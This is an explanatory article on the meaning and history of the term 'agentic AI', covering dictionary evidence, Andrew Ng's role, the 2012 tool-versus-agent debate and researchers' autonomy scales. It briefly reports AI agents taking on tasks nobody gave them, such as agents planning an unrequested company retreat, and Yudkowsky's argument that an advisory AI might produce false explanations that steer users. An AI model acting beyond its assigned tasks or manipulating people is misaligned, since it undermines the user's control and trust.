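# Agentic AI: what the term means and when such systems first appeared

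## What an AI agent is and which starting dates are proposed

Agentic AI is the current name for artificial intelligence systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human involvement. People apply it to programs that write and test software, run errands on the web or handle a company's correspondence. Most such programs in 2026 are built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The older word "agent" covers much more, including robots and software from decades before ChatGPT. Neither term has an agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, still found no standard meaning for "agent". Sources also disagree, as a result, about whether the first agentic systems appeared in the 1960s, in the 1990s, in 2022 or in 2025.

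### One trip, booked three ways

Booking a trip is one of the most cited examples, according to *Les intelligences artificielles à l’heure de la vague agentique* (2026), an introductory note from CIANum, the French state's advisory council on AI. Suppose someone in Lyon wants a weekend in Lisbon in May for under 500 euros.

A fixed script could book a trip by following steps that a programmer wrote in advance: open one airline's site, look up the Friday evening flight, buy the ticket with a stored card if it costs less than 150 euros, then reserve a room at a particular hotel. The script spends real money and can run overnight, unattended, but the programmer made all the choices when writing it. If the hotel is full, the script stops, and the traveller has a flight but nowhere to stay.

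A chatbot that only advises is more flexible but does less. Newsday (2025) described chatbots as "all talk and no action". The traveller describes the plan and gets back a few paragraphs on neighbourhoods, airlines and when to buy. The answer can take account of things no programmer foresaw, such as a bad knee and Lisbon's hills, but the traveller still has to do the booking.

An agent completes the same request itself. It reads the traveller's calendar to find a free weekend, searches for flights and rooms, and compares prices. The cheapest flight falls on a weekend when hotels are expensive, so the agent tries the next weekend, finds a combination within the budget and pays. In CIANum's version of the example, the agent may or may not ask for approval along the way, and this difference is important.

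An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. In this example, the goal is a weekend in Lisbon within the budget. The surroundings, which researchers call the environment, are everything outside the agent that it can read or change, in this case the calendar, the booking sites and the traveller's bank account. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) also counts other people and other agents as part of the environment, which matters when two agents are bidding for the last room.

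The chatbot is a generative model, a system that produces text, images or other content in response to an input. More specifically, it is a large language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The first ChatGPT consisted only of such a model, according to *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview from the French data protection authority, the CNIL.

A model of that sort can only write. To let it act, developers connect it to tools, which are software such as a flight search or a payment service, and add a description of each tool to the text the model reads. When the job requires a price, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in the details, such as a flight search from Lyon to Lisbon on 8 May. The software around the model, known as the harness, reads the request, runs the search and returns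 the results as text. The model then writes its next request or reports that the job is done. A language-model agent is a large language model running in such a loop. The harness also keeps the agent's memory and enforces its permissions, so developers can use a harness setting to control whether the agent may pay without asking, without changing the model.

Several agents that interact or divide a task among themselves form a multi-agent system. For example, one could look for flights and another for rooms while a third keeps the total under 500 euros. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025), a Spanish computer scientist's critique of the new vocabulary, includes competition as well as cooperation in its definition of these systems. The traveller's agent haggling with the hotel's agent would therefore also qualify.

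Words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand when applied to AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty products, states that such words refer to computational processes and do not attribute consciousness or human-like intention to the systems.

### Autonomy and agency

Autonomy here means the extent to which a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps, and agency means the extent to which it pursues goals by choosing its own means. A thermostat has a great deal of autonomy but next to no agency. It runs unattended for years, sensing the temperature, comparing it with the setting and switching the heating on or off. If somebody leaves a window open in January, it keeps the boiler burning all night, because it has no representation of windows and no other way to keep the room warm.

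Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research define this idea more exactly. In their terms, a system has functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts its behaviour to maintain or improve its performance when that relation changes. The thermostat meets only the first condition, and in the simplest possible way, by reacting to the current reading. It contains no model of the fact that burning gas warms a room. A self-driving car models how steering and braking affect its position and speed, and it adapts to road conditions.

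The fixed script for the Lisbon trip is in the same category as the thermostat. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes one agent of this kind and one with the opposite profile. The first has only a calculator as its tool but works through calculations in the background without supervision. The second has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent therefore has more autonomy and less agency. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, because developers can make the same model with the same tools ask about everything or about nothing.

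*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes a different definition of autonomy from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own learning. By that standard, the thermostat has no autonomy. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. The trip-booking agent has only autonomy in means, because it picks the flight but does not decide that its owner needs a holiday. CIANum reserves the highest of its five levels for systems that could set their own goals, and says that no system has reached it.

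The date of the first agent depends heavily on whether a thermostat counts as one. IBM's history of the subject, *The evolution of AI agents*, calls it "a simple reflex agent" and notes that rudimentary automatic thermostats have existed since at least the 1600s. If they count, the first agent appeared some three centuries before the computer, and only the word "AI" limits the history of AI agents to modern times. Speakers at an Oxford symposium, as reported by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert in *Reckoning with AI Agents*, placed the thermostat at the bottom of a spectrum that rises through robot vacuum cleaners to self-driving cars. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead classes it as a "delegated system" that falls below the minimum for an agent, because it only compares a temperature with a set point and cannot appraise what is significant.

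### What "minimal human involvement" can mean

Descriptions of agentic AI nearly always refer to a reduced human role. Staufer and colleagues write of "limited human involvement", while *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses the phrase "minimal human supervision". Such phrases don't distinguish between the several things a person might stop doing.

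A person might leave the steps of a task unspecified, which Chan and colleagues call underspecification. Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, open the papers, follow up the bibliographies and compile the notes, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that browsed the web, could already do this to some extent.

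Or the person might stop approving the steps. Chan and colleagues use a separate term, directness of impact, for the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without human intervention. CNIL's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a joint note with CIANum, opens with a definition in which approval is optional, so an agent that asks before paying for the flight is still agentic under that definition. Feng and colleagues place such an agent on the fourth of their five levels, where the user is an "approver". It contacts the user only when it cannot get any further alone, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. Feng and colleagues worry about users who lose interest and approve whatever appears, in which case the human is involved only nominally.

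Finally, the person might stop monitoring the agent. At the fifth and highest level of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is an "observer" who can no longer give input but can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. An agent that nobody monitors therefore falls outside the scale. Such scales are older than these systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, which concerned the remote operation of undersea equipment.

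A system can run without supervision even if it doesn't choose its own steps. A fixed script can make purchases overnight with nobody approving or watching them, though a programmer specified every step. A trip-booking agent may plan a whole weekend by itself and then wait two days for its owner to click "confirm". Calling a system the first to work with minimal human involvement therefore means little unless we know what the humans had stopped doing.

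### The rival dates

The earliest starting point usually proposed is Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own movements, which the Stanford Research Institute developed in the 1960s. Researchers on multi-agent systems tend to start with their own field. *What is ‘agentic AI’?*, a notice from the Lyon laboratory LIRIS introducing a history by its member Maxime Morge, puts the start in the 1980s, while Botti points to the definitions and conferences of the 1990s. Von Csefalvay, in *What I talk about when I talk about agentic AI*, considers ReAct a key step. This method from 2022–23 joined a language model's writing to actions. The latest date, 2025, comes from products and publicity. Julien Siebert, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, reported the expectation that it would be the year of agents.

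| Proposed start | What appeared then | Who gives this date |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Shakey, a robot that planned and carried out its own movements | CIANum; IBM |
| 1980s and 1990s | Multi-agent systems and software agents | Morge, in the notice from LIRIS; Botti |
| 2022–23 | Large language models in loops, choosing actions and seeing the results | von Csefalvay; IBM, which extends the period to 2024 |
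| 2024–25 | Usable products, and the spread of the word "agentic" | Staufer and colleagues and Siebert for the products; CIANum and Newsday for the word |

The table could be longer. Lassiter and Bent, for instance, trace the term "agent" in computer science to the 1970s.

IBM and CIANum each appear twice without contradicting themselves, which suggests that the dates may refer to different things: an idea, a design, a capability, a product or a word. These are easy to confuse. CIANum says that applying the word "agentic" to computer systems is nothing new, and gives Shakey as an example. But the existence of that machine in the 1960s isn't evidence that anybody called it agentic at the time, and CIANum itself describes the word as dormant until the middle of 2024.

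Botti argues that "agentic AI" is a buzzword for what his field has long called agents, and that those who use it risk reinventing ideas and designs the field already has. A report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Boston Consulting Group, quoted by Newsday, calls agentic AI a "new class of systems". Both views would be correct if the design were thirty years old and the ability to make it work on ordinary tasks were recent. Botti himself calls the agents that run on language models a new and promising wave.

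The case for 2024–25 also has a weakness. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 products they studied came out, or gained major agentic features, in those two years. But they chose the products from those available to the public at the end of 2025, and any such list will lean towards recent launches. They also describe a surge in deployment rather than the first appearance of agents, and they trace the notion of artificial agency back through reinforcement learning and software engineering to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and feedback. The OECD generally uses "agentic AI" only for several co-ordinated agents. Under that usage, a single agent that books the Lisbon trip would not be an example of agentic AI, whenever it first did so.

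## The word "agentic" in dictionaries and dated texts

The adjective "agentic" is much older than the products that companies now call agentic. Chemists used it first. Merriam-Webster's *agentic*, a dictionary page last updated in January 2025, records uses from the 1800s for substances involved in reactions, such as an "agentic oxide". Psychologists adopted the word in the second half of the twentieth century but gave it different meanings, and some of that confusion remains in the term "agentic AI".

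### Self-assertion and obedience

The Oxford English Dictionary cites an early use of "agentic" by the American psychologist David Bakan, according to Kaur's 2026 CNN article *In the AI industry, ‘agentic’ takes on a life of its own*. In a 1966 essay, Bakan applied the word to the self-assertive side of the psyche. Psychologists who follow him contrast agentic behaviour, which aims at status, mastery or independence, with communal behaviour, which builds relationships. For example, an employee seeking promotion is being agentic, while one who helps colleagues settle a quarrel is being communal.

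Albert Bandura, who did most to spread the word in academic writing, used it more to describe control than ambition. In his *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* (1986), as Botti summarises it, people are agentic because they act intentionally and shape their own lives instead of only reacting to events. Someone who gives up cigarettes by avoiding the friends he smokes with is agentic in this sense, even if he isn't self-assertive. Bakan's essay predates the 1970s social psychology in which Botti places the word's first appearance.

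Stanley Milgram used "agentic" in nearly the opposite sense. In his experiments at Yale in the 1960s, volunteers gave what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to a "learner", in fact an actor, because the man running the experiment told them to. Milgram described the obedient volunteers as being in an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes and so no longer feels responsible for what he does. He was therefore applying the word to people who, by Bandura's standard, had surrendered their agency.

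Both meanings come from the noun "agent", which can mean someone who acts or someone who acts for another person. Kaur illustrates this with baseball, where a free agent may sign for any team that wants him, but the agent who negotiates his contract has to follow his wishes. The Languagehat blog post *Abebe On Language* quotes a New York Times column in which Nitsuh Abebe calls the double meaning very handy for the technology industry. A company can make its model sound like a helper while boasting that it works perfectly well without people.

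The agent that books a weekend in Lisbon fits both senses. It picks the flights itself, as Bandura's word would suggest, but it acts on someone else's request, as in Milgram's. The person who delegates a job and the one who does it may have different priorities, which economists call the principal-agent problem. John Horton, an economist at MIT, told Kaur that AI agents raise similar problems, since people struggle to get what they want from them and the agents sometimes take on tasks nobody gave them. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up entirely with AI agents. After he joked to them that their chat about weekend hikes sounded like the start of a company retreat, they exchanged more than a hundred messages planning one while he was away.

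Milgram's use of "agentic" is also a warning about responsibility, because his volunteers felt that the blame lay elsewhere. Chan and colleagues apply the word to algorithms and guard against a similar shift of blame. They argue that people can recognise agency in a system but should still stress the human responsibility to prevent harm.

Milgram's book about his experiments, *Obedience to Authority*, came out in 1974, eight years after Bakan's essay, but popular histories of the word sometimes begin with him. The Spectator's *Are you ready for agentic AI* finds one of the word's first uses in a study of his experiments. A book about obedience would also be an unlikely source for a word that software companies use to advertise initiative.

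### Tools and agents

People argued over whether AI should act on its own well before "agentic" became a popular term. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, did not recommend donations to the institute, which worked on the dangers of future superhuman AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent, acting in the world to maximise some goal. He thought that people could build a tool instead.

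Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores many routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then shows the user A, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries out A. For the Lisbon trip, the tool would display a flight and the agent would buy it.

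If the calculation is a separate step, programmers can decide what the system does with the result, and some systems can run either as agents or as tools. IBM's Watson was in what Karnofsky called "agent mode" when it answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. He considered tools safer because a program that only displays its results has no motive to trick the reader, and because people can examine a plan before it is carried out. He also expected advanced AI to be built as tools by default, since practically all the software he knew of already was.

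Karnofsky anticipated several objections. One was that a tool might need to gather more data before it could answer, and that gathering data is itself an action. He replied that the tool could work from the data it had and recommend to its user what else to collect. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless was unlikely to slow down and apply the institute's safety theory.

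Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He objected that plain English made the tool sound much simpler than it would be. Designers of a route planner would use a search method that finds a good path without scoring every possible route, and a machine that answered questions about anything would have to leave far more possibilities unchecked. Its advice would therefore depend on how it searched as well as on what its user wanted.

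Displaying the answer is also harder than it looks. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of move sequences. A more advanced tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check the claim by reading the sequence. The programmers might try to score the tool's explanations by their effect on the user. Yudkowsky argued that if they scored only whether the user ended up with a good outcome, the highest-scoring explanation might be a false one that led to that outcome. If they scored the user's happiness, it might be one that led the user to take drugs.

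He also disputed the point about existing software. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval. Most code runs this way, and in his view it only seems otherwise because people notice the small part they interact with.

The writer Gwern later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay linked from LessWrong's *Tool AI* page, that agents will outperform tools even if tools are safer. One reason Gwern gave is that a person who has to approve every proposal slows the system down. Another is that choosing what to look up or calculate next is already an action, so a system that learns to make such choices well will also give better answers. Tool owners therefore have a commercial reason to turn their tools into agents.

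Each side was right about something. The first ChatGPT was a strikingly capable tool in Karnofsky's sense, and a harness that requires a person's approval before paying for a flight applies his distinction between calculating and acting. But companies soon connected the same kind of model to payment systems, browsers and code, much as Gwern's argument implied they would. Yudkowsky's worry about advice that influences its reader also remains, and it applies even to chatbots that take no action beyond replying.

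The people in this debate mostly used the noun "agent". Karnofsky wrote of "agent mode" and "agent-AGI", meaning an artificial general intelligence that acts. Alternatives to "agentic" were still in use a decade later. LessWrong lists a July 2022 post titled *Agenty AGI – How Tempting?* and a May 2023 post about a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to ban "executive-AI".

### The adjective reaches AI

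*Word* (O'Toole, 2023), a note sent to the American Dialect Society's mailing list on 1 June 2023, lists some early uses of "agentic" for machines. The oldest of these is from Louis-Philippe Demers's 2010 article on robots as performers, *Machine performers: Neither agentic nor automatic*. Demers suggested that people watching such a robot waver between seeing a mechanism and seeing an intention, and he used "agentic" for the intention.

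O'Toole's next example is directly about AI, though it concerns machines that did not exist when it was written. David Jilk's *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, submitted in April 2016, opens with a general formal description of agentic behaviour and of standards for judging it. It also questions whether researchers should speak with certainty about managing the risks of artificial general intelligence.

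This list gives only a minimum age for the usage, and someone may well have described a computer as "agentic" earlier. The list is consistent with Merriam-Webster, which dates the AI sense to the 2010s. The dictionary derives that sense from the computing noun "agent", a program that automates certain tasks, while Botti starts from Bandura's psychology. Both could be right, since a researcher in 2016 might easily have known the noun from computing and the adjective from psychology.

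Botti also describes an older justification for applying such words to machines. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can often predict what a complex system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Saying that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen helps us predict its moves, whether or not the program wants anything. Ann Mische, a sociologist at Notre Dame who has written on how to define agency, is not persuaded that "agentic" is the right word for AI. She told Kaur that people often confuse agency with autonomy, and that the autonomy of AI is a myth because the software acts on networks of word associations.

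In February 2023 Chan and colleagues used "increasingly agentic" in the title of a paper on algorithmic harms, and said they meant the word in a narrow sense. The next example in O'Toole's note, from the end of that May, is about Voyager, a system that used a large language model to play the computer game Minecraft. Researchers at Nvidia and several American universities had just described it in a paper, and Alan Thompson wrote in his newsletter *The Memo* that it was a sign of language models "becoming agentic". O'Toole points out that the paper itself does not use the word.

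OpenAI adopted the term that December in a white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. "Agentic" was still a specialist's word. Von Csefalvay, who has written about his part in how the phrase came into use, recalls that the idea of language models doing things was relatively novel in late 2023.

### Andrew Ng and the coinage claim

Many people associate the term with Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the online learning company Coursera. In Salesforce's *Andrew Ng on Building with AI*, the company's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, tells Ng that he "helped coin" it. Ng neither accepts nor rejects the credit, but replies that researchers were wasting time on what counts as an agent and that he suggested a spectrum instead. State of AI (2026), a website of machine-generated summaries, quotes him as recalling that he "started using the word 'agentic AI'"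 and labels the passage an origin story.

Ng did not coin the word "agentic". His talks on the subject began in March 2024, almost eight years after Jilk's paper and a year after Chan and colleagues' paper. The exact phrase "agentic AI" appeared in the title of OpenAI's white paper three months before the talks began. Ng's own recollections also put his thinking about the word later than Chan and colleagues' title. In June 2024 he dated it to "a few months ago". On stage in *State of Agents with Andrew Ng*, a conversation that getAbstract's *Andrew Ng* (2025) dates to 28 May 2025, he placed it about a year and a half earlier, which would be late 2023.

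The claim that Ng popularised the term has better support. In the same conversation, Harrison Chase, whose company LangChain makes software for building agents, told Ng that he often cites Ng's idea of asking how agentic an application is. Ng was also promoting agents to a wide audience by spring 2024. Lorica (2024), in *Generative AI in the Real World*, introduced a podcast with him on 23 May by asking whether listeners had had an "agentic moment", meaning the surprise of seeing an AI make a plan and carry it out. According to Savarese, eight million people have taken Ng's classes.

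Some of this praise comes from interested parties. LangChain makes courses with Ng's company, DeepLearning.AI, and Salesforce sells agents under the name Agentforce. But the dates fit, and Newsday, which has no such connection, also credits Ng with helping to popularise the adjective. He probably did a lot to spread it among developers in the first half of 2024. His role in the public boom of 2025 is much less clear, because OpenAI, Gartner and many advertisers had used the word by then.

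### Why Ng wanted an adjective

Ng gave his reasons in a June 2024 letter to readers, *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong* (Ng, 2024), which began by comparing machine learning with statistics. He wrote that machine learning has been generous about what belongs to it. Its introductory courses include linear regression by least squares, which Legendre and Gauss were using in the early 1800s. By contrast, some twenty years before the letter, Ng saw statistics departments declare that new work in machine learning wasn't really statistics. He thinks this is one reason machine learning developed mainly in computer science.

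He did not want people who built agents to make the statisticians' mistake. The noun "agent" leads people to ask whether a system is one or not. He wrote that prompting a language model once clearly doesn't make an agent, while a system that takes a broad instruction, plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is one. But people were also building systems in between, such as programs that prompt a model several times and have it criticise its own drafts. With the adjective, everyone could call these systems agentic to different degrees and get on with the work. Beginners could start with something simple and make it more sophisticated later.

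Milind Tambe, a Harvard professor who has worked on multi-agent systems for three decades, told Newsday that researchers in the 1990s already agreed that some software seemed more like an agent than other software, with no perfect dividing line. They still used the noun "agent", and Tambe said he was "amused" by the sudden popularity of the adjective "agentic".

If being agentic is a matter of degree, as in Ng's usage, then which system was the first depends on the threshold chosen, and Ng's is low. In the 2025 conversation he described many of the business opportunities he saw as "fairly linear workflows". In one of his examples, employees look at a form on a website, run a web search and check a database for compliance problems. Software that did the same in a fixed order, with a language model reading the form, would count as slightly agentic, though it would closely resemble the fixed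 script for the Lisbon trip.

### From developers to T-shirts

In the same letter, Ng wrote that both technical and non-technical people said "agent", but that mainly technical people said "agentic" "(for now!)". He was therefore more likely to read an article about "agentic" workflows, because it was less likely to be "marketing fluff". In the 2025 conversation, he said that marketers picked up the term around the middle of the summer of 2024, which would have been only weeks after the letter, and started putting it on everything.

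On 21 October 2024, Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, put agentic AI at the top of its list of strategic trends for 2025. *Agentic AI* (2026), a page on the vocabulary-tracking website EarlyTerms, treats that day as the date the term emerged, but the exact phrase had appeared in OpenAI's title ten months earlier. Elsewhere the page describes it as the date the term went mainstream, which is more plausible. The three AI examples on Merriam-Webster's page date from 27 October to 20 November 2024, within about a month of Gartner's list. This doesn't prove that the list had any effect, since editors like fresh examples, but they had to go back to 2023 for the page's two examples from psychology and education.

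By November 2025, the word "agentic" had appeared on a T-shirt made for an AI consulting company. Newsday printed a photograph of the shirt and wrote that what makes a product agentic "depends on who's selling it". Amazon's cloud computing division had a vice president of agentic AI. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who has worked on AI assistants for decades, complained that companies were applying the word to any action a computer takes, even looking something up on the web. The newspaper asked Ng whether he still considered "agentic" a sign of technical understanding, but he did not respond.

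When the University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Agentic* (2025) discussed the word, the Oxford English Dictionary still had no entry for it. Dictionary.com's *agentic* shows how much the balance between the word's meanings had shifted by the end of 2026.

| Date | Dictionary | How it treated "agentic" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Wiktionary | An entry, with no quotation about machine intelligence under the two most relevant senses | O'Toole |
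| June 2023 | Oxford English Dictionary | No entry, though the word occurs in a quotation under "substantivity" | O'Toole |
| January 2025 | Merriam-Webster | A page in its slang section, with AI as the main use | Merriam-Webster |
| June 2025 | Oxford English Dictionary | Still no entry | University of Richmond |
| 2026 | Oxford English Dictionary | Cites Bakan's use of 1966 | Kaur |
| November 2026 | Dictionary.com | AI sense first of three, before the senses for people and for activities | Dictionary.com |

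The Oxford entry therefore seems to have appeared between June 2025 and some point in 2026. These dates don't show when people began to use the word, because lexicographers wait until a usage has spread. The Oxford editors waited about sixty years after Bakan.

### Counting searches and papers

Google searches for "agentic" rose from near obscurity in late 2024 to a peak in the autumn of 2025, according to Newsday. Some of those people may not have been looking for software, and the search counts don't distinguish between the word's meanings. In Silicon Valley, "agentic" is also a compliment for people who take the initiative without waiting for permission. Kaur repeats a report that interviewers ask candidates for AI jobs whether they are "agentic" or "mimetic", with "agentic" being the preferred answer.

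Academic interest rose just as steeply. Staufer and colleagues found more than twice as many papers in Google Scholar mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" for 2025 as for 2020 to 2024 combined, or more than ten times the yearly average for that period. However, the count combines "AI agent", which researchers have used for decades, with "agentic AI", which was rare before 2024, so we can't tell from it how much of the growth came from the word "agentic". It may also include papers that mention agents only in passing.

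Researchers publish more papers every year on nearly everything, which affects any raw count of a phrase. To account for this, *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) measures "agentic AI" per 100,000 works in computer science and compares it with phrases from earlier periods, such as "agent communication language" and "semantic web service". According to the paper, searching for "agentic AI" misses work from before 2023 on agents built around language models, because researchers used other terms. Additional searches for "LLM agent", and for "autonomous agent" together with "LLM" (large language model), recover more of that work.

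Counts of this kind can show when people took an interest, and here they agree with the marketers' summer date and Gartner's autumn date. They are a poor guide to what the systems could do. In 2025, while searches were climbing, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said that agents were "just not working" and would need about a decade, as Kaur recounts. Searching research papers for "agentic" would also be a poor way to date these systems, because it would find Jilk's 2016 paper, which described no working machine, and miss the Voyager paper, which described one.

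## Definitions proposed by researchers

Computer scientists were arguing about the word "agent" some thirty years before marketers adopted "agentic". In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeated a colleague's remark that "what is an agent?" embarrassed their field just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed mainstream AI. They thought it hardly mattered if people building useful systems disagreed about words, but warned that without some discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term.

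Most definitions proposed by researchers fall into three families. The broad definition of the 1990s counts almost anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them as an agent. Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree and propose scales for it. A more recent group reserves the term "agentic AI" for several agents that work together.

### Why a thermostat can count as an agent

The 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook gives one of the broadest definitions, under which an agent is anything that can be seen as sensing its surroundings and changing them through effectors, such as a robot's wheels. Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that this could cover every program. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, a payroll program perceives timesheets and acts by producing payslips. Russell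 and Norvig would probably not have objected, since they meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They compared ten existing definitions, plus a mailing list FAQ that deliberately gave no definition, and then wrote their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this definition on two counts. Its payslips don't normally change the data it reads next, and it stops after one run until somebody starts it again. A spell checker that someone runs on a finished letter fails in the same way, but one that monitors a person's typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might qualify.

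A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent because it is part of the room, reads the temperature repeatedly, and changes its own next reading by switching on the heating. They accepted this, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". They conceded that their class of agents was too large to be much use as it stood, and suggested narrowing it by adding properties, such as the ability to learn or to move from one computer to another. The textbook authors David Poole and Alan Mackworth, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes in his collection *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, also list thermostats as agents, alongside worms, dogs, airplanes and countries.

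Wooldridge and Jennings set a higher bar, though they called it the "weak" notion of agency. Their agent has four properties:

- autonomy, meaning that it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability, meaning that it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of agent-communication language
- reactivity, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time
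- pro-activeness, meaning that it takes the initiative towards a goal and does not only respond

A thermostat is autonomous and reactive, but it has no language for communicating with other agents and takes no initiative, so it seems to fall short of even the weak notion of agency. Some people in the 1990s counted thermostats as agents, but not everybody did, contrary to a common belief.

Under the stronger notion, researchers also describe or build the system in terms normally used for people, such as belief, intention and obligation. Such terms are useful when a mechanism is too complicated to follow in detail. Wooldridge and Jennings borrowed an example from Yoav Shoham, another agent researcher, to show how easily the terms can be applied where they don't help. We could consistently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want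 it to, but this adds nothing because we already understand how a switch works.

In *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter from 1999, Wooldridge defined an agent as a computer system in some environment that can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. His examples included a thermostat and xbiff, a small program that checked for new email and changed an icon on the screen. He set a stricter standard for an *intelligent* agent, which must also be reactive, pro-active and social.

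Wooldridge considered these properties more demanding than they look. A program that follows a plan works well until conditions change partway through, and then it may crash. A program that responds to every change may never pursue a goal long enough to reach it. He compared these failures to managers who press on with a doomed project and managers who keep switching projects, and he thought that how to balance the two was still essentially an open problem. Social ability also involves more than exchanging data, and can mean negotiating with others who have different goals or paying them to cooperate.

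The 1995 paper opens with a scene in which a digital assistant sees an email accepting its owner's conference paper. Without being asked, the assistant consults several databases and presents the cheapest and most convenient travel options, but it does not buy a ticket. Wooldridge and Jennings said they were not claiming that such systems were imminent, but the scene shows that researchers had the idea of a travel-planning agent by the mid-1990s.

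### Scales of agency and autonomy

Chan and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree. They listed four characteristics and proposed that a system has more agency the more of them it shows, particularly in combination. Underspecification means leaving the steps to the system, and directness of impact means letting it act without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it is designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period. An agent booking the Lisbon trip plans in this sense if it checks hotel prices before it buys a flight, because the flight dates determine which nights it must book.

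Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are autonomous but do not have agency. These robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adapt and achieve complex goals in complex settings with "limited direct supervision". It divides agenticness into four components.

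Goal complexity is how hard the system's goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about law and programming scores higher than one that only sorts the same questions into two categories. Environmental complexity is how complicated a setting the system can succeed in, so an expert at every board game scores higher than an expert at chess alone. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. A human customer-service worker scores higher on this than an automated system that follows rules. Independent execution is the extent to which the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention or supervision. A car that can drive itself under certain conditions has some of this ability.

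Shavit and colleagues wrote that there was "no clear line" between agents and systems like GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year. They reserved "agentic AI systems" for those with a high degree of agenticness but set no threshold. They noted that developers were already making language models more agentic by adding web browsing and the ability to run code. In a footnote, they described Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as part of an earlier generation of agentic systems. This is a broad use of the term, since Deep Blue only played chess.

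In a 2025 paper on governing agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and combine the grades into an "agentic profile". Unlike a single score, the profile shows how systems differ on each property, so readers don't have to decide whether an excellent chess program is more agentic than a mediocre personal assistant.

OpenAI's fourth component combines how well a system would manage alone with how much its owner lets it do alone, though the two can vary independently. Feng and colleagues measure only the second. They take one agent with a fixed model and tools, give it the same request for research on generative AI in the United States, and vary what the user does.

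At the lowest level, the user is an "operator", who plans the work, searches and reads, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked and completes lines of code. A "collaborator" edits the agent's draft plan and divides the tasks, perhaps keeping the data analysis and leaving the reading to the agent. A collaborator can also take over any of the agent's work at any time, which a "consultant" may not be able to do. With a consultant, the agent leads, and the user comments on its findings, asks for changes or pauses it. At the two highest levels, the user is an "approver" and then an "observer".

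This scale makes it easier to say what "minimal human involvement" means in a particular product. However, Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so an agent that consults its user at every step could rank low in autonomy even though no person is involved.

### Does agentic AI need more than one agent?

The most official attempt to clarify the terminology is the OECD's February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. It identifies the features that existing definitions mention most often and matches them with the parts of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. The paper covers 18 sources, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

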